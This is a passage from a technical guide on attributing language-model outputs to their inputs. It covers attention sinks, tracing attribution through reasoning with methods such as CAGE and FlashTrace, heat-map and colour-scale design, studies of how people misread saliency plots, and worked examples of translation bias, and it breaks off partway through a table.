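Formatting tokens pose a similar problem within the prompt. Nguyen's measurements showed that they can receive a large share of the importance without contributing relevant content. The first token is the most common attention sink. A likely reason for such sinks is that an attention head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head.

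Dropping such a token keeps the other tokens in the same order but inflates their shares. Suppose the opening marker has 60% of the importance, "France" 24%, "capital" 8% and the remaining words 8% combined. Without the marker, "France" rises to 60%, which makes it look far more decisive than its original share did.

There is good reason to drop the first token when the scores come from attention. The model generates text from left to right, so the first position can attend only to itself, and its internal state is the same whatever the user writes after it. Weight on that position therefore cannot be weight on the user's words. This argument doesn't apply to a full stop, a line break or the marker at the end of the user's message, because these positions can attend to everything before them and may carry information about it.

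Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, found evidence that the model uses positions of this kind. Their method, FlowTracer, treats attention as a flow from the question to the answer and measures how much passes through each token. On school-level maths problems, the tokens with the most flow were typically punctuation, line breaks, repeated variable names and mathematical operators. When they blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model generate again, the answer changed in 45.9% of cases for high-flow tokens, 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-flow tokens. The experiment does not isolate the effect of punctuation, because the high-flow group also includes symbols that obviously matter in mathematics, but the result still makes a blanket rule against punctuation and line breaks risky.

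Pan and colleagues report the opposite danger, that formatting and connecting words near the explained text can receive more importance than their meaning warrants. Both findings can be true, because a line break may carry information from the previous sentence without itself being a reason for the answer. A plot that assigns high importance to the line break is then accurate about the position but doesn't help the reader find where the information came from.

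The best compromise is to keep every token in the calculation and show the skipped ones as a single total, such as "formatting tokens: 60%". The analyst can still leave them out when setting the colour scale. Removing them without saying so is the worst option, because readers will take the remaining percentages as shares of the whole.

### When reasoning comes between the prompt and the answer

Discarding the scores of generated tokens distorts the distribution most when a model reasons before it answers. For example, a model is given the problem "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens. How many are left?" It writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10", and then answers "10". It can copy the answer from its own reasoning, so the direct scores of "3", "4" and "2" in the prompt may be close to zero, although the answer depends on all of them.

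Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the importance, and more than 90% when the reasoning was longer. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10%, compared with less than 10% when it reasoned first. These figures come from a single example, so they show the mechanism but not how large the effect usually is.

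Scoring only the prompt while holding the reasoning fixed avoids the self-attribution fallacy, but it leaves out the prompt's influence on the reasoning. To include that influence, a method has to trace it through the generated tokens.

### How CAGE works

Walker and Ewetz proposed a way to do this in December 2025, called Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE). It works with any method that can score all earlier tokens, including generated ones:

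1. Score every generated token against all the tokens before it.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to one.
4. Follow the influence through all intermediate tokens.
5. Add up the results for the tokens to be explained, and keep only the prompt columns.

Step 4 is a matrix formula. Let A be the table of normalised scores, with a row and a column for every token and with zeros in the prompt's rows. The total influence is

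Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influences, A² those that pass through one intermediate token, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. The series ends by itself because a token can influence only later tokens.

With two prompt tokens and two generated tokens, the table might look like this:

| | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | Generated token 1 |
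|---|---|---|---|
| Generated token 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Generated token 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose the analyst wants to explain generated token 2. Its direct scores are 0.1 for each prompt token, so row attribution rates them as equally important. But 0.8 of its importance lies on generated token 1, which itself depended mostly on prompt token 1. CAGE passes that 0.8 back:

- prompt token 1: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74
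- prompt token 2: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26

The two scores add up to one, so no importance remains on generated tokens. The matrix formula is the better one to implement, because the paper's formula for a single token, read literally, stops after one intermediate token.

CAGE makes less difference when the analyst explains both generated tokens together. Row attribution then gives 0.9 and 0.3, or 75% and 25%, and CAGE gives 1.54 and 0.46, or 77% and 23%. The early tokens of an answer depend on the prompt directly, so the total already includes the right prompt tokens. Propagation matters most when explaining a conclusion at the end of a long text.

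It also makes the treatment of attention sinks more important, because removing a sink before the calculation can change the ranking of the other tokens. Suppose generated token 1 puts 0.8 on a sink and 0.2 on the word A, and generated token 2 puts 0.4 on the word B and 0.6 on generated token 1. With the sink included, A gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B gets 0.4. If the analyst removes the sink first and rescales the row, generated token 1 depends entirely on A, so A gets 0.6 and ranks above B.

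### How CAGE performed

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, from 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied both to five base methods: removing sentences, context length probing (which removes sentences and measures the shift in the whole next-token distribution), ReAGent, Integrated Gradients, and attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients. All scores were for sentences. There were three datasets:

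- **Facts** gives the model nine statements drawn from Wikipedia claims and asks it to list three. The analyst explains two of the three.
- **Math** consists of word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted as distractors. The analyst explains the final sentence of the solution.
- **MorehopQA** asks questions that require both finding information in a text and reasoning about it.

Attribution coverage, measured on Math, is the fraction of relevant sentences that receive roughly an equal share of the importance. With four relevant sentences, an equal share is 25%, and a sentence counts as covered if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5%. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. The table shows the three comparisons it lost and two of its largest gains.

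| Base method and model | Row attribution | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Integrated Gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| Removing sentences, Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 |
| ReAGent, Qwen 3 4B | 0.196 | 0.458 |

The losses are much smaller than the standard deviation between examples, which is 0.2 to 0.3. In the first row, Integrated Gradients covered the relevant sentences of Llama 3 8B's prompts badly under both procedures, so propagation did not make up for poor base scores. The methods that remove or replace text gained the most, probably because removing a prompt sentence hardly changes a conclusion that the model has already worked out in its reasoning.

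Coverage rewards an even spread over the relevant sentences, whether or not the model used them equally. If one sentence supplied half of what the model needed, an accurate map would fail the test for that sentence. The deletion results do not depend on equal use, because they measure how quickly the probability of the original output falls as the highest-ranked sentences are removed from the prompt. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across the three datasets, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. However, some margins were as small as 0.185 against 0.184, and the comparisons are not all independent, since one of the two deletion measures is the other plus a penalty.

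Walker and Ewetz also give an example in which the model listed the second, third and fifth of five facts. When they used CAGE to explain the last two facts listed, it also gave some importance to the second fact in the prompt. They interpret this as the model keeping track of which facts it had already used. That may be right, but CAGE would produce the same pattern whenever the later sentences put any weight on the first sentence of the output, for example because they copy its format.

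### What CAGE assumes

The calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is that influence is linear, so a prompt token's influence on the reasoning can be multiplied by the reasoning's influence on the answer. This assumption can fail when the answer uses only part of an intermediate step. Suppose the model writes "Tom has 12 apples" and later answers "24". "Tom" and "12" in the prompt both shaped the sentence, but only "12" matters for the answer. If whole sentences are scored, CAGE credits both. Scoring individual tokens reduces the problem, but a single position can also carry several pieces of information.

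The other assumption is that negative influence can be ignored. Suppose three prompt tokens score +6, +2 and −7. After clipping, the first two get 75% and 25%, and the third gets nothing, although it has the strongest effect. Clipping can also remove indirect support. A prompt token may support the answer by suppressing a statement that would have counted against it. The links from the token to the statement and from the statement to the answer are both negative, so clipping sets both to zero.

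Walker and Ewetz clip the scores because negative numbers make the propagation unstable. Products of negative links keep changing sign, and the terms cancel when summed. Wang and colleagues, however, consider negative scores informative in reasoning. Early segments of a solution often have a negative total, yet they establish the problem and explore approaches that the model later corrects. Using absolute values instead of clipping would keep these segments visible, but it would count opposition as support. A practical solution is to plot the negative scores from the original table next to the CAGE map.

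Normalising the rows keeps the totals from growing out of control. Without it, if every generated token put a weight of 3 on the one before it, ten steps would multiply the influence by 59,049. But normalising also discards the overall size of the weights, so rows of (0.02, 0.01) and (8, 4) both become (0.67, 0.33). A generated token that hardly depended on its input then passes on as much importance as one that depended on it heavily. The final shares always add up to one, so CAGE cannot show that an answer came mainly from what the model learned in training.

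Walker and Ewetz tested clipping and row normalisation on 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B. When the base method removed sentences, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 with both, 0.212 with clipping alone and 0.214 with neither. For attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients, the scores in the same order were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, so clipping alone was slightly better than the full procedure. They conclude that relaxing either condition consistently makes results worse, but their results support this only for sentence removal. On the larger Qwen 3 14B, the choice made no difference to the attention-based method.

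### Faster tracing, images and conversations

Filling in the whole table takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. FlashTrace, from Pan and colleagues, instead treats a span of text as one target. It adds up the model's internal vectors over the span and estimates how much the total would shrink without each earlier token's contribution. It takes the answer as the first target and the reasoning as the second, weighting each reasoning token by the importance it received in the first round. The prompt's scores from the second round are scaled by the share of importance that went to the reasoning in the first. With one such hop through the reasoning, the small example above gives 0.74 and 0.26, the same as CAGE.

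For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, and the fastest older method took more than 38 minutes. In the variable assignment problems, FlashTrace placed 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, while no other method exceeded 25%. One drawback of adding up vectors is that two positions with opposite content can partly cancel.

How much the tracing itself contributes is less clear. On MorehopQA, FlashTrace had a deletion score of 0.127 with no hop through the reasoning, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. These results are practically tied, although the paper describes the version without hops as performing poorly. FlashTrace's advantage over older methods on that dataset must therefore come from how it scores a span. Pan and colleagues did not report this comparison for the variable assignments, where tracing should help most.

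Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, extend the idea to models that reason about images. Their method, VTRACE, follows all paths, as CAGE does, but multiplies the influence by a factor γ at each step:

R = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

W holds the direct scores, with negative ones set to zero. VTRACE divides the whole matrix by its largest entry instead of normalising each row, which preserves differences in strength between rows. With γ = 1 and CAGE's normalised matrix, the formula would give the same result as CAGE. In one example, an officer's cap in a picture was important evidence for the answer. It ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st when Yuan and colleagues followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all paths.

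Images also create a problem of scale, because text tokens tend to get higher scores than image patches. To correct for this, VTRACE masks the image, the text and then both, and divides the combined effect between them using Shapley values. Suppose masking the image lowers the log-probability of the response by 6, masking the text lowers it by 10, and masking both lowers it by 12. The image's share is (6 + 12 − 10) / 2 = 4 and the text's share is 8, so VTRACE rescales the image patches' scores to make up a third of the total. The same correction could help with any prompt whose parts have very different score levels, such as instructions and a long document.

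Tokengeist, from Tang and colleagues, traces claims through conversations in which an AI agent uses tools. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Direct attribution points to the previous turn, where a tool confirmed the cancellation but returned nothing about insurance. Tokengeist instead finds the turn where the agent worked out that the customer was eligible, and from there reaches the booking record and the customer's statement about their health. At each step it follows at most three turns, and it links every tool result to the request that produced it.

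Tang and colleagues tested this on airline and retail conversations. With averaged attention and AT2 as base methods, tracing raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average. As a control, they replaced the attention scores with a simple comparison of meanings. Tracing still raised the share from 40% to 77%, but the chains it found were mostly wrong. Much of the gain therefore comes from working backwards through the conversation, while finding the correct intermediate steps depends on the scores.

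Language models produced the correct chains in this test, and people checked a sample. In the airline and retail conversations, small open models also scored text that GPT-4.1 had written. The results show that Tokengeist can find where in the transcript a claim's information came from, but not necessarily what caused GPT-4.1 to write the claim. Tang and colleagues also had the open models regenerate the agent's turns and explain their own text. Tracing again beat direct attribution, but the team could score only the conversations whose new turns stayed close to the originals.

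## Plotting the distribution, and how people perceive the plots

How the analyst displays the final scores depends mainly on the length of the prompt and on whether the plot should explain one output or many.

| Display | What it shows | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Input-by-output heat map | A distribution for each generated token | Short prompts with short answers |
| Bar chart | One distribution | Comparing the sizes of scores |
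| Line chart | One distribution over hundreds of positions | Finding where in a long prompt the importance lies |
| Coloured text | One distribution, as shading behind the words | Reading the prompt and the scores together |
| Sentence view | One score per sentence or paragraph | Long prompts |
| Interactive selection | The distribution for any output the user selects | Exploring a long answer |

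### Heat maps and tables

A heat map shows the whole attribution matrix, with a cell for every pair of input and generated tokens. The Captum library's worked example uses a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and explains why a Llama 2 model would continue it with a list of hobbies. The prompt has 18 tokens and the continuation has 15, so the plot has 270 cells.

Captum puts the generated tokens in rows and the input tokens in columns, and prints each score in its cell to four decimal places. Each column is 1.3 inches wide, so an 18-token prompt takes up more than 23 inches, and a 100-token prompt would need almost 11 feet. Using larger units makes the plot narrower. If the user defines only the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as inputs in the 18-token prompt about Dave, the plot has five columns instead of 18.

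One version of this smaller plot compares "Palm Coast" with "Seattle". "Palm Coast" gets a positive score for "playing golf" and a negative one for "hiking". The heat map shows these two effects separately, whereas a single score for the whole answer would add them together, and they would partly cancel.

Inseq arranges its tables the other way round, with inputs in rows and generated tokens in columns. For models that write from left to right, the rows include the generated prefix, while Captum plots only the prompt. The same answer can therefore fill the whole table in Captum but leave an empty triangle in Inseq. Inseq can also add a row below the table with the probability of each generated token, which helps readers spot tokens that were almost certain, such as the second half of a name.

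Sarti and colleagues released version 0.7.0 of Inseq on 2 February 2026 and version 0.7.1 on 6 March. They titled the February release "Interactive Visualizations, New Aggregators and more", so the current version offers more than static tables.

### Bar and line charts

Captum draws a bar chart of each input's score for the whole answer, with positive scores in blue above the axis and negative scores in red below it. Readers can compare the bars with an axis, and the bars are all the same width, however long the word is. Captum cuts labels off at 50 characters, so a reader may not recognise a long sentence from its label.

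A bar chart of several hundred tokens has no room to label every bar. A line chart of score against position shows which part of the prompt has the highest scores, and the analyst can label only the peaks. But the line suggests values between tokens, where none exist, and smoothing it can hide a single decisive word. Thin, unlabelled bars avoid both problems.

### Coloured text and sentence views

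Coloured text keeps the prompt readable because the scores appear as shading behind the words. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that gives higher-scoring text darker shading. Users can view scores for tokens, words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, or define their own units.

In one of their examples, a developer writes a prompt for recommending restaurant dishes and includes three sample recommendations for the model to imitate. A customer likes cheese but cannot eat eggs. The model's response mentions that quiche Lorraine contains eggs but suggests trying it anyway.

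The developer selects this recommendation and switches to the sentence view. One of the darkest lines is in the analysis in the second sample, where it says that onion soup contains onions, which that customer dislikes. The next line still recommends the soup, probably because of a copying mistake. The highlighted line is correct, so the map helps the developer find the right part of the prompt but does not identify the error.

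Sequence Salience normally shades the text as it would appear on a page. It can also put each token in its own box, which is more precise but harder to read. Tenney and colleagues warn that long passages will look more important in the normal view than their scores justify. They did not find this a major problem in their examples, but they call that evidence anecdotal.

The sentence view adds to the problem because it sums token scores, so a long sentence tends to get darker shading as well as a larger shaded area.

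### Selecting part of the output

A long answer has many distributions, and most readers need only a few. Sequence Salience computes the scores for whichever word or sentence the user clicks in the answer. If the user selects several words, the tool produces one distribution for all of them. It uses the gradient norm and input times gradient because they are fast enough for interactive work. Users can also enter an answer the model did not give and see which parts of the prompt would support it.

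Two maps side by side show how a change to the prompt affects the scores. In another example from Tenney and colleagues, a Gemma model set up a school maths problem correctly but miscalculated, and its scores were spread evenly over earlier answers in the prompt. When the developer removed the calculation notes from the prompt, the numbers needed for the calculation stood out much more clearly. The model still got the answer wrong, so the more focused map did not indicate better reasoning.

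Software can also make the selection for the user. An example in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq* gives GPT-2 the context "George was sick yesterday" and the sentence "His colleagues asked him to come", which the model continues with "to the hospital". Inseq selects the generated tokens that depend strongly on the context, in this case only "hospital", and then traces it back to "sick". The result is easy to read, but it hides any token that falls just below the selection threshold.

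*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that combines an interactive heat map with a written explanation. ELIA uses Inseq to compute the scores for text generated by OLMo 2. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then writes the explanation from the heat map and a list of its highest scores.

Eighteen computer science students tried the interactive heat map and two other displays, which showed how OLMo represents different tasks and how information flows through its internal features. The heat map's median rating for ease of use was 3 out of 5, the lowest median in the study. The students also rated its page as a whole significantly lower than the other two pages.

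The students still did well on the comprehension questions, with novices averaging 95% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts. That is possible, but the questions may have been easy, and the study had no comparison group without the explanations.

ELIA also checks the written explanations automatically. Depending on the attribution method, 87% to 92% of the claims about heat maps passed. The check compares the text with the scores, so it cannot show whether the scores are faithful to the model. It can also pass claims that go beyond the scores. One explanation included the claim that the word "The" played a significant part because it set a formal tone. This claim passed because the word's average score was above a threshold, although importance scores do not measure tone.

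### Sequential and diverging colours

A sequential colour scale runs from light to dark in a single colour. It suits scores that cannot be negative, such as gradient norms and attention weights. A diverging scale uses two colours with a neutral one between them, and it suits scores that can be positive or negative.

On a diverging scale, the neutral colour should stand for zero. Captum ensures this by using the largest absolute score in the matrix as the limit in both directions. Dark blue is the positive limit, white is zero, and dark red is the negative limit.

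Colour limits that are not symmetric around zero can make a score appear to have the wrong sign. Suppose the scores run from −1 to 3 and the software stretches the colours over that range. White then stands for 1, the midpoint. A token that scores 0.5 supports the answer, but it gets a red tint and looks like evidence against it.

Inseq also centres its colours on zero, but by default it combines gradient scores with the L2 norm, which is never negative, so half of the colour scale goes unused. Because this removes the signs before Inseq draws the table, a reader who sees no negative cells may wrongly conclude that nothing in the prompt counted against the answer.

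A single very high score can make everything else look pale. If an attention sink scores 0.6 and the most important content word scores 0.06, the word gets a tenth of the full colour. Sequence Salience has a control that strengthens the colours. Strengthening them makes weaker scores visible, but also makes them look more important without changing their values, so two screenshots are comparable only if they use the same setting.

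### One colour scale or one for each generated token

A heat map can use one colour scale for the whole matrix or a separate scale for each generated token. The invented scores below are for the generated token "Paris" and the full stop after it. The percentages give the colour strength, with 100% as the darkest.

| Generated token | Values shown | The | capital | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Score | 0.40 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
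| Full stop | Score | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Paris | Colour, one scale for the matrix | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Full stop | Colour, one scale for the matrix | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Paris | Colour, separate scales | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Full stop | Colour, separate scales | 100% | 25% | 50% |

If all rows share one colour scale, the full stop's row is almost white, which correctly shows that the prompt had little effect on it. If each row has its own scale, "The" is as dark in the full stop's row as "France" is in the row for "Paris", even though the score for "The" is 25 times smaller.

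Captum uses one colour scale for the whole matrix. Inseq does too, but by default it first divides the scores for each generated token by their sum. In the example, "The" then gets 0.57 of the full stop's total and "France" gets 0.77 of the total for "Paris". On the shared scale, "The" appears at 74% of full strength, so the plot looks much more like one with a separate scale for each generated token than like a plot of the original scores.

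A single scale better shows which parts of the answer depended on the prompt. Separate scales show which input mattered most for each generated token. With separate scales, the analyst can print each token's total next to its scores, here 10.4 for "Paris" and 0.56 for the full stop, so that readers can compare the totals.

The same problem arises between plots. Inseq uses one maximum for examples displayed together, but examples plotted separately each get their own unless the analyst sets the limits by hand.

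### How people misread coloured text

Even with a suitable colour scale, people may not read the scores as intended. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) told 50 crowdworkers that a model had judged the sentiment of sentences from online reviews. Each worker saw 150 short sentences with the words shaded in red, and rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7.

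The shading was random and differed for each worker. If people relied only on the colours, a word's length or meaning would not affect its rating. Long words were no darker on average than short ones, so an effect of length would have to come from how people perceived the plot.

Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so the workers mostly read the plot as intended. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ones, which suggests that the workers were also drawing on their own view of what should matter when judging sentiment.

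The workers' comments support this. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. Another counted four shades in a sentence and gave a word a 3 because it was the third darkest. Workers also tended to treat a very faint colour as no colour.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 participants and a model that supposedly checked facts. They ran a third experiment in English with 60 participants and real Integrated Gradients scores from a sentiment model. In 2023, several of the same researchers ran a similar study with sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows which features had a statistically significant effect on the ratings of coloured text.

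| Feature | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |

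Word length is the only feature with an effect in all four columns. The effects of the others may depend on the language and the kind of text. German, for example, capitalises every noun. A "no" in the third column is weaker evidence, because only 3,000 of that experiment's 9,000 ratings were for ordinary coloured text.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

The other 6,000 ratings in the third experiment were of two alternatives: a bar chart with one bar per word and a fixed scale from 0 to 1, and coloured text with corrected shading. To correct the shading, Schuff and colleagues used the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words lighter or darker.

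Bar charts almost completely removed the effect of word length, but most other distortions remained. The effect of rank was one of them, even though Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed scale to help people judge each score by itself.

The corrected colours removed the gradual change in ratings as people saw more sentences, but replaced the original word-length effect with a different one that was just as strong. A correction based on one group of readers and texts may also fail for another, so bar charts are the safer choice.

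The bar chart result comes from a single experiment with short sentences, so it provides little evidence about charts with hundreds of bars, where the labels may be illegible.

### Neighbouring words

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), the Wikipedia study, tested whether the colour of one word affects how people see the next. Its 100 participants believed a model was separating facts from non-facts. Random scores were shown to 64 of them, and the other 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model.

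Neighbouring words affected the ratings in two opposite ways. One was contrast, where a word looked less important next to a darker word and more important next to a lighter one. With random scores, this happened when the two words did not form a phrase. The other was assimilation, where a word's rating moved towards its neighbour's. This happened when a moderately shaded word formed a phrase with the word to its left. For example, a dark "New" could make "York" look more important.

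The general finding is better supported than the details. With random scores, the effect of an unrelated word on the left was clear (p = 0.002). The effects of an unrelated word on the right (p = 0.049) and of a left-hand word in the same phrase (p = 0.038) were only just significant, and would not be after a standard correction for four tests. With SHAP scores, the effects within a phrase came from the word on the right instead. Jacovi and colleagues suggest this is because SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other.

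### Evidence on generated text

Both studies presented the model as a classifier and did not test explanations of generated text. ELIA's user study involved generated text but measured usability and comprehension. Yin and Neubig measured whether explanations helped people predict which word GPT-2 preferred. Neither of these tested whether people misperceive the scores, so it is uncertain how far the first two studies' findings apply to plots for text generators.

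Some of them probably apply, because a tool that shades a prompt to explain one generated word shows the reader almost the same display as in the experiments. Long words still cover more area, and the words in a phrase are still coloured next to each other. People may also have strong expectations about which words in a prompt should have led to an answer.

A heat map is different because every cell in a column has the same width. Word length should therefore matter less, but each cell has neighbours above and below it, which could produce new contrast effects. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments with a prompt and a generated answer. If they used random scores, they wouldn't need to run an attribution method.

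### Recommendations

Coloured text works well for finding important passages but poorly for comparing individual words. If a decision depends on whether one word scored higher than another, the analyst should add a bar chart of the highest-scoring words or print their scores. Two decimal places are usually enough, since most attribution methods aren't precise enough to justify four.

Names and fixed phrases such as "New York" should be treated as single units where the attribution method allows. This removes the effect of one half on the other, although Jacovi and colleagues did not test this remedy. For whole sentences, bars of equal width are better than shading because sentences vary in length far more than words do.

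Every coloured plot needs a key with numbers, and plots that readers will compare need the same scale limits. A key will probably not stop people from judging colours against each other, since the fixed scale of the bar charts did not stop them from doing this with bars. Readers may overlook faint colours, so tokens that the method did not score should have a separate marking, such as grey text, to distinguish them from tokens with low scores.

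A few practice examples are probably not enough training, since ratings in the German experiment kept changing until people had seen about 75 sentences. Anyone who asks people to compare two models or methods using such plots should therefore mix the plots in random order. Otherwise, the second set may look more important only because people saw it later.

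## Reading a distribution: patterns and a worked example

An attribution matrix is easiest to read one generated token at a time. Sarti and colleagues published a small example from the translation model M2M-100, which translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan". "Leraar" means a male teacher and "zijn" means "his", so the translation changes the teacher from a woman to a man.

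The scores come from input times gradient. Each column shows the scores for one generated Dutch word, and the rows list the English words followed by the Dutch words generated so far.

| Language | Input word | De | leraar | verliest | zijn | baan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| English | teacher | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| English | loses | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
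| English | her | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| English | job | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Dutch | De | | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Dutch | leraar | | | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Dutch | verliest | | | | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | zijn | | | | | 0.26 |
| | *Probability of the Dutch word* | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

### The column for "zijn"

In the "zijn" column, "her" has the highest score at 0.21, followed by "verliest" (loses) at 0.18 and "leraar" at 0.13. "Teacher" has only 0.03. The model gave "zijn" a probability of 0.65, so it preferred the wrong word by a wide margin.

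Sarti and colleagues suggest that the model has a strong prior bias towards masculine forms. On this reading, it first produced the male noun "leraar" and then a matching pronoun, with little influence from the English noun.

The column fits that account but doesn't establish it. "Verliest" scores higher than "leraar" and has no gender. "Leraar" also gets 0.17 in the column for "verliest", a verb form that would be the same for a woman. The 0.13 that "leraar" gets for "zijn" may therefore have nothing to do with gender.

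The 0.21 for "her" is also ambiguous. Inseq's default L2 norm makes every score in the table positive, so the scores show the strength of each influence but not its direction. "Her" probably made a possessive pronoun more likely but a masculine one less likely. A contrastive score with "haar" (her) as the foil would separate these two effects.

Finally, 0.03 is only the direct score of "teacher" for "zijn". "Teacher" also scored 0.20 for "leraar", which scored 0.13 for "zijn". The product of these two scores, 0.026, is the indirect score of "teacher", and adding it nearly doubles the total to 0.056.

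### The missing 19%

The eight scores in the "zijn" column add up to 0.81, although by default Inseq scales each column to add up to one. Rounding eight scores to two decimals can change the total by at most 0.04, so the table must leave out some rows. The other columns add up to 0.57, 0.77, 0.75 and 0.86.

Sarti and colleagues don't say what they left out of the table, but it was most likely the special tokens, which have no rows. M2M-100 uses such tokens to mark the language and the end of the English sentence, and it begins the Dutch sentence with two more.

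The gap makes it unclear whether "zijn" depended more on the English sentence or on the Dutch words before it. The English words total 0.44 and the Dutch words 0.37. If all of the missing 0.19 belonged to the special tokens at the start of the translation, the Dutch side would total 0.56, more than the English side.

### What swapping the noun adds

Sarti and colleagues then replaced "leraar" with "leerkracht", a gender-neutral word for a teacher, and subtracted one set of scores from the other. Judging by the column labels, both versions contained the correct pronoun "haar". The swap raised the probability of "haar" by 0.20. The noun's importance for "haar" rose by 0.18, and the importance of "her" fell by 0.10.

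The change in probability is better evidence than anything in the first table, because it shows that the choice of noun affects the pronoun. But the noun may not explain the whole error. With "zijn" at 0.65, "haar" had at most 0.35 before the swap and so at most 0.55 after it. Besides removing the gender, the swap also made the rest of the sentence follow a word the model would rarely have generated, since it gave "leerkracht" a probability of only about 0.05.

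One sentence cannot show a general bias either, so Sarti and colleagues used a Turkish–English model to translate 49 sentences of the form "O bir teknisyen", where "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". The model's translation used "she" in five of them. The occupation word tended to have more importance for the pronoun in the translation when the occupation had a more unequal gender balance in US labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.25 for the gradient norm and 0.22 for input times gradient, but for Integrated Gradients it was only 0.09 and not significant.

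The difference between the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" correlated more strongly with the share of women in the occupation (0.44 in absolute value) than any of the importance scores did. Comparing those two probabilities would have been more informative about bias in this model than a heat map.

### A question with a false premise

*Usable XAI* includes a map of a longer exchange. The user asks who the French president was in 1250, and the model replies that there was no president in France in 1250. Wu and colleagues read the reply in three parts. "There was no" depends mostly on "Who" and "president", "president in France" depends on "France" and "1250", and "in 1250" depends on "1250".

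"1250" already matters for "president in France", before the model writes the date. This could be because the model detected the conflict between the date and the office, or because it was about to repeat the date and was already processing it. Asking the same question about 1995 would help to separate these explanations, because the question would still include a date but without the conflict.

Wu and colleagues' scaling affects what such a map can show. In their case studies, they divide the scores for each output word by the highest one, sort them into ten levels and set the lowest levels to zero. Every output word therefore has at least one cell at full brightness, as it would with its own colour scale, and any score up to a fifth of the maximum disappears. An input with a dark cell may still have had some influence, but much less than the strongest input.

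### Diagonals

The Dutch table has two diagonals. From "leraar" onwards, each Dutch word's highest English score is on the word it translates. Among the earlier Dutch words, each word's highest score is always on the word just before it.

A diagonal usually means that the output follows the order of the input. Translating between similar languages, copying a passage and working through a list all produce one. Sarti and colleagues interpret the diagonal in their results as a sign that translation models tend to go through the input in order instead of using the wider context.

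It does not show that the output is correct, because the 0.21 for "her" lies exactly on the diagonal and the word it points to is the mistake.

### Bright rows and columns

Sometimes one input token is bright for nearly every output token, which appears as a bright row in Inseq's layout and a bright column in Captum's. The token may really influence the whole answer, as "French" does in the instruction "reply in French", or it may be an attention sink. *ADAG* (2026), which traces how neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct influence each other, found that most of the attribution for neurons in later layers went to the first token, and left that token out of its input profiles.

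A simple check is to change the prompt's content but keep its format. If the line stays equally bright, the wording is probably not the reason for its brightness.

A bright line for one output token, by contrast, means that its raw scores are high for many inputs. The token isn't necessarily an important word. Wu and colleagues point out that function words such as "the" and "is" often get much larger scores than nouns and verbs, so they normalise each output word separately. After normalisation, a bright line appears only if many inputs have scores close to the highest score for that word.

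### Importance on recent tokens

*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly importance can move from the prompt to the model's own words. In its example, the model continues the prompt "To innovate, one should" with "think outside the box".

| | think | outside | the | box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
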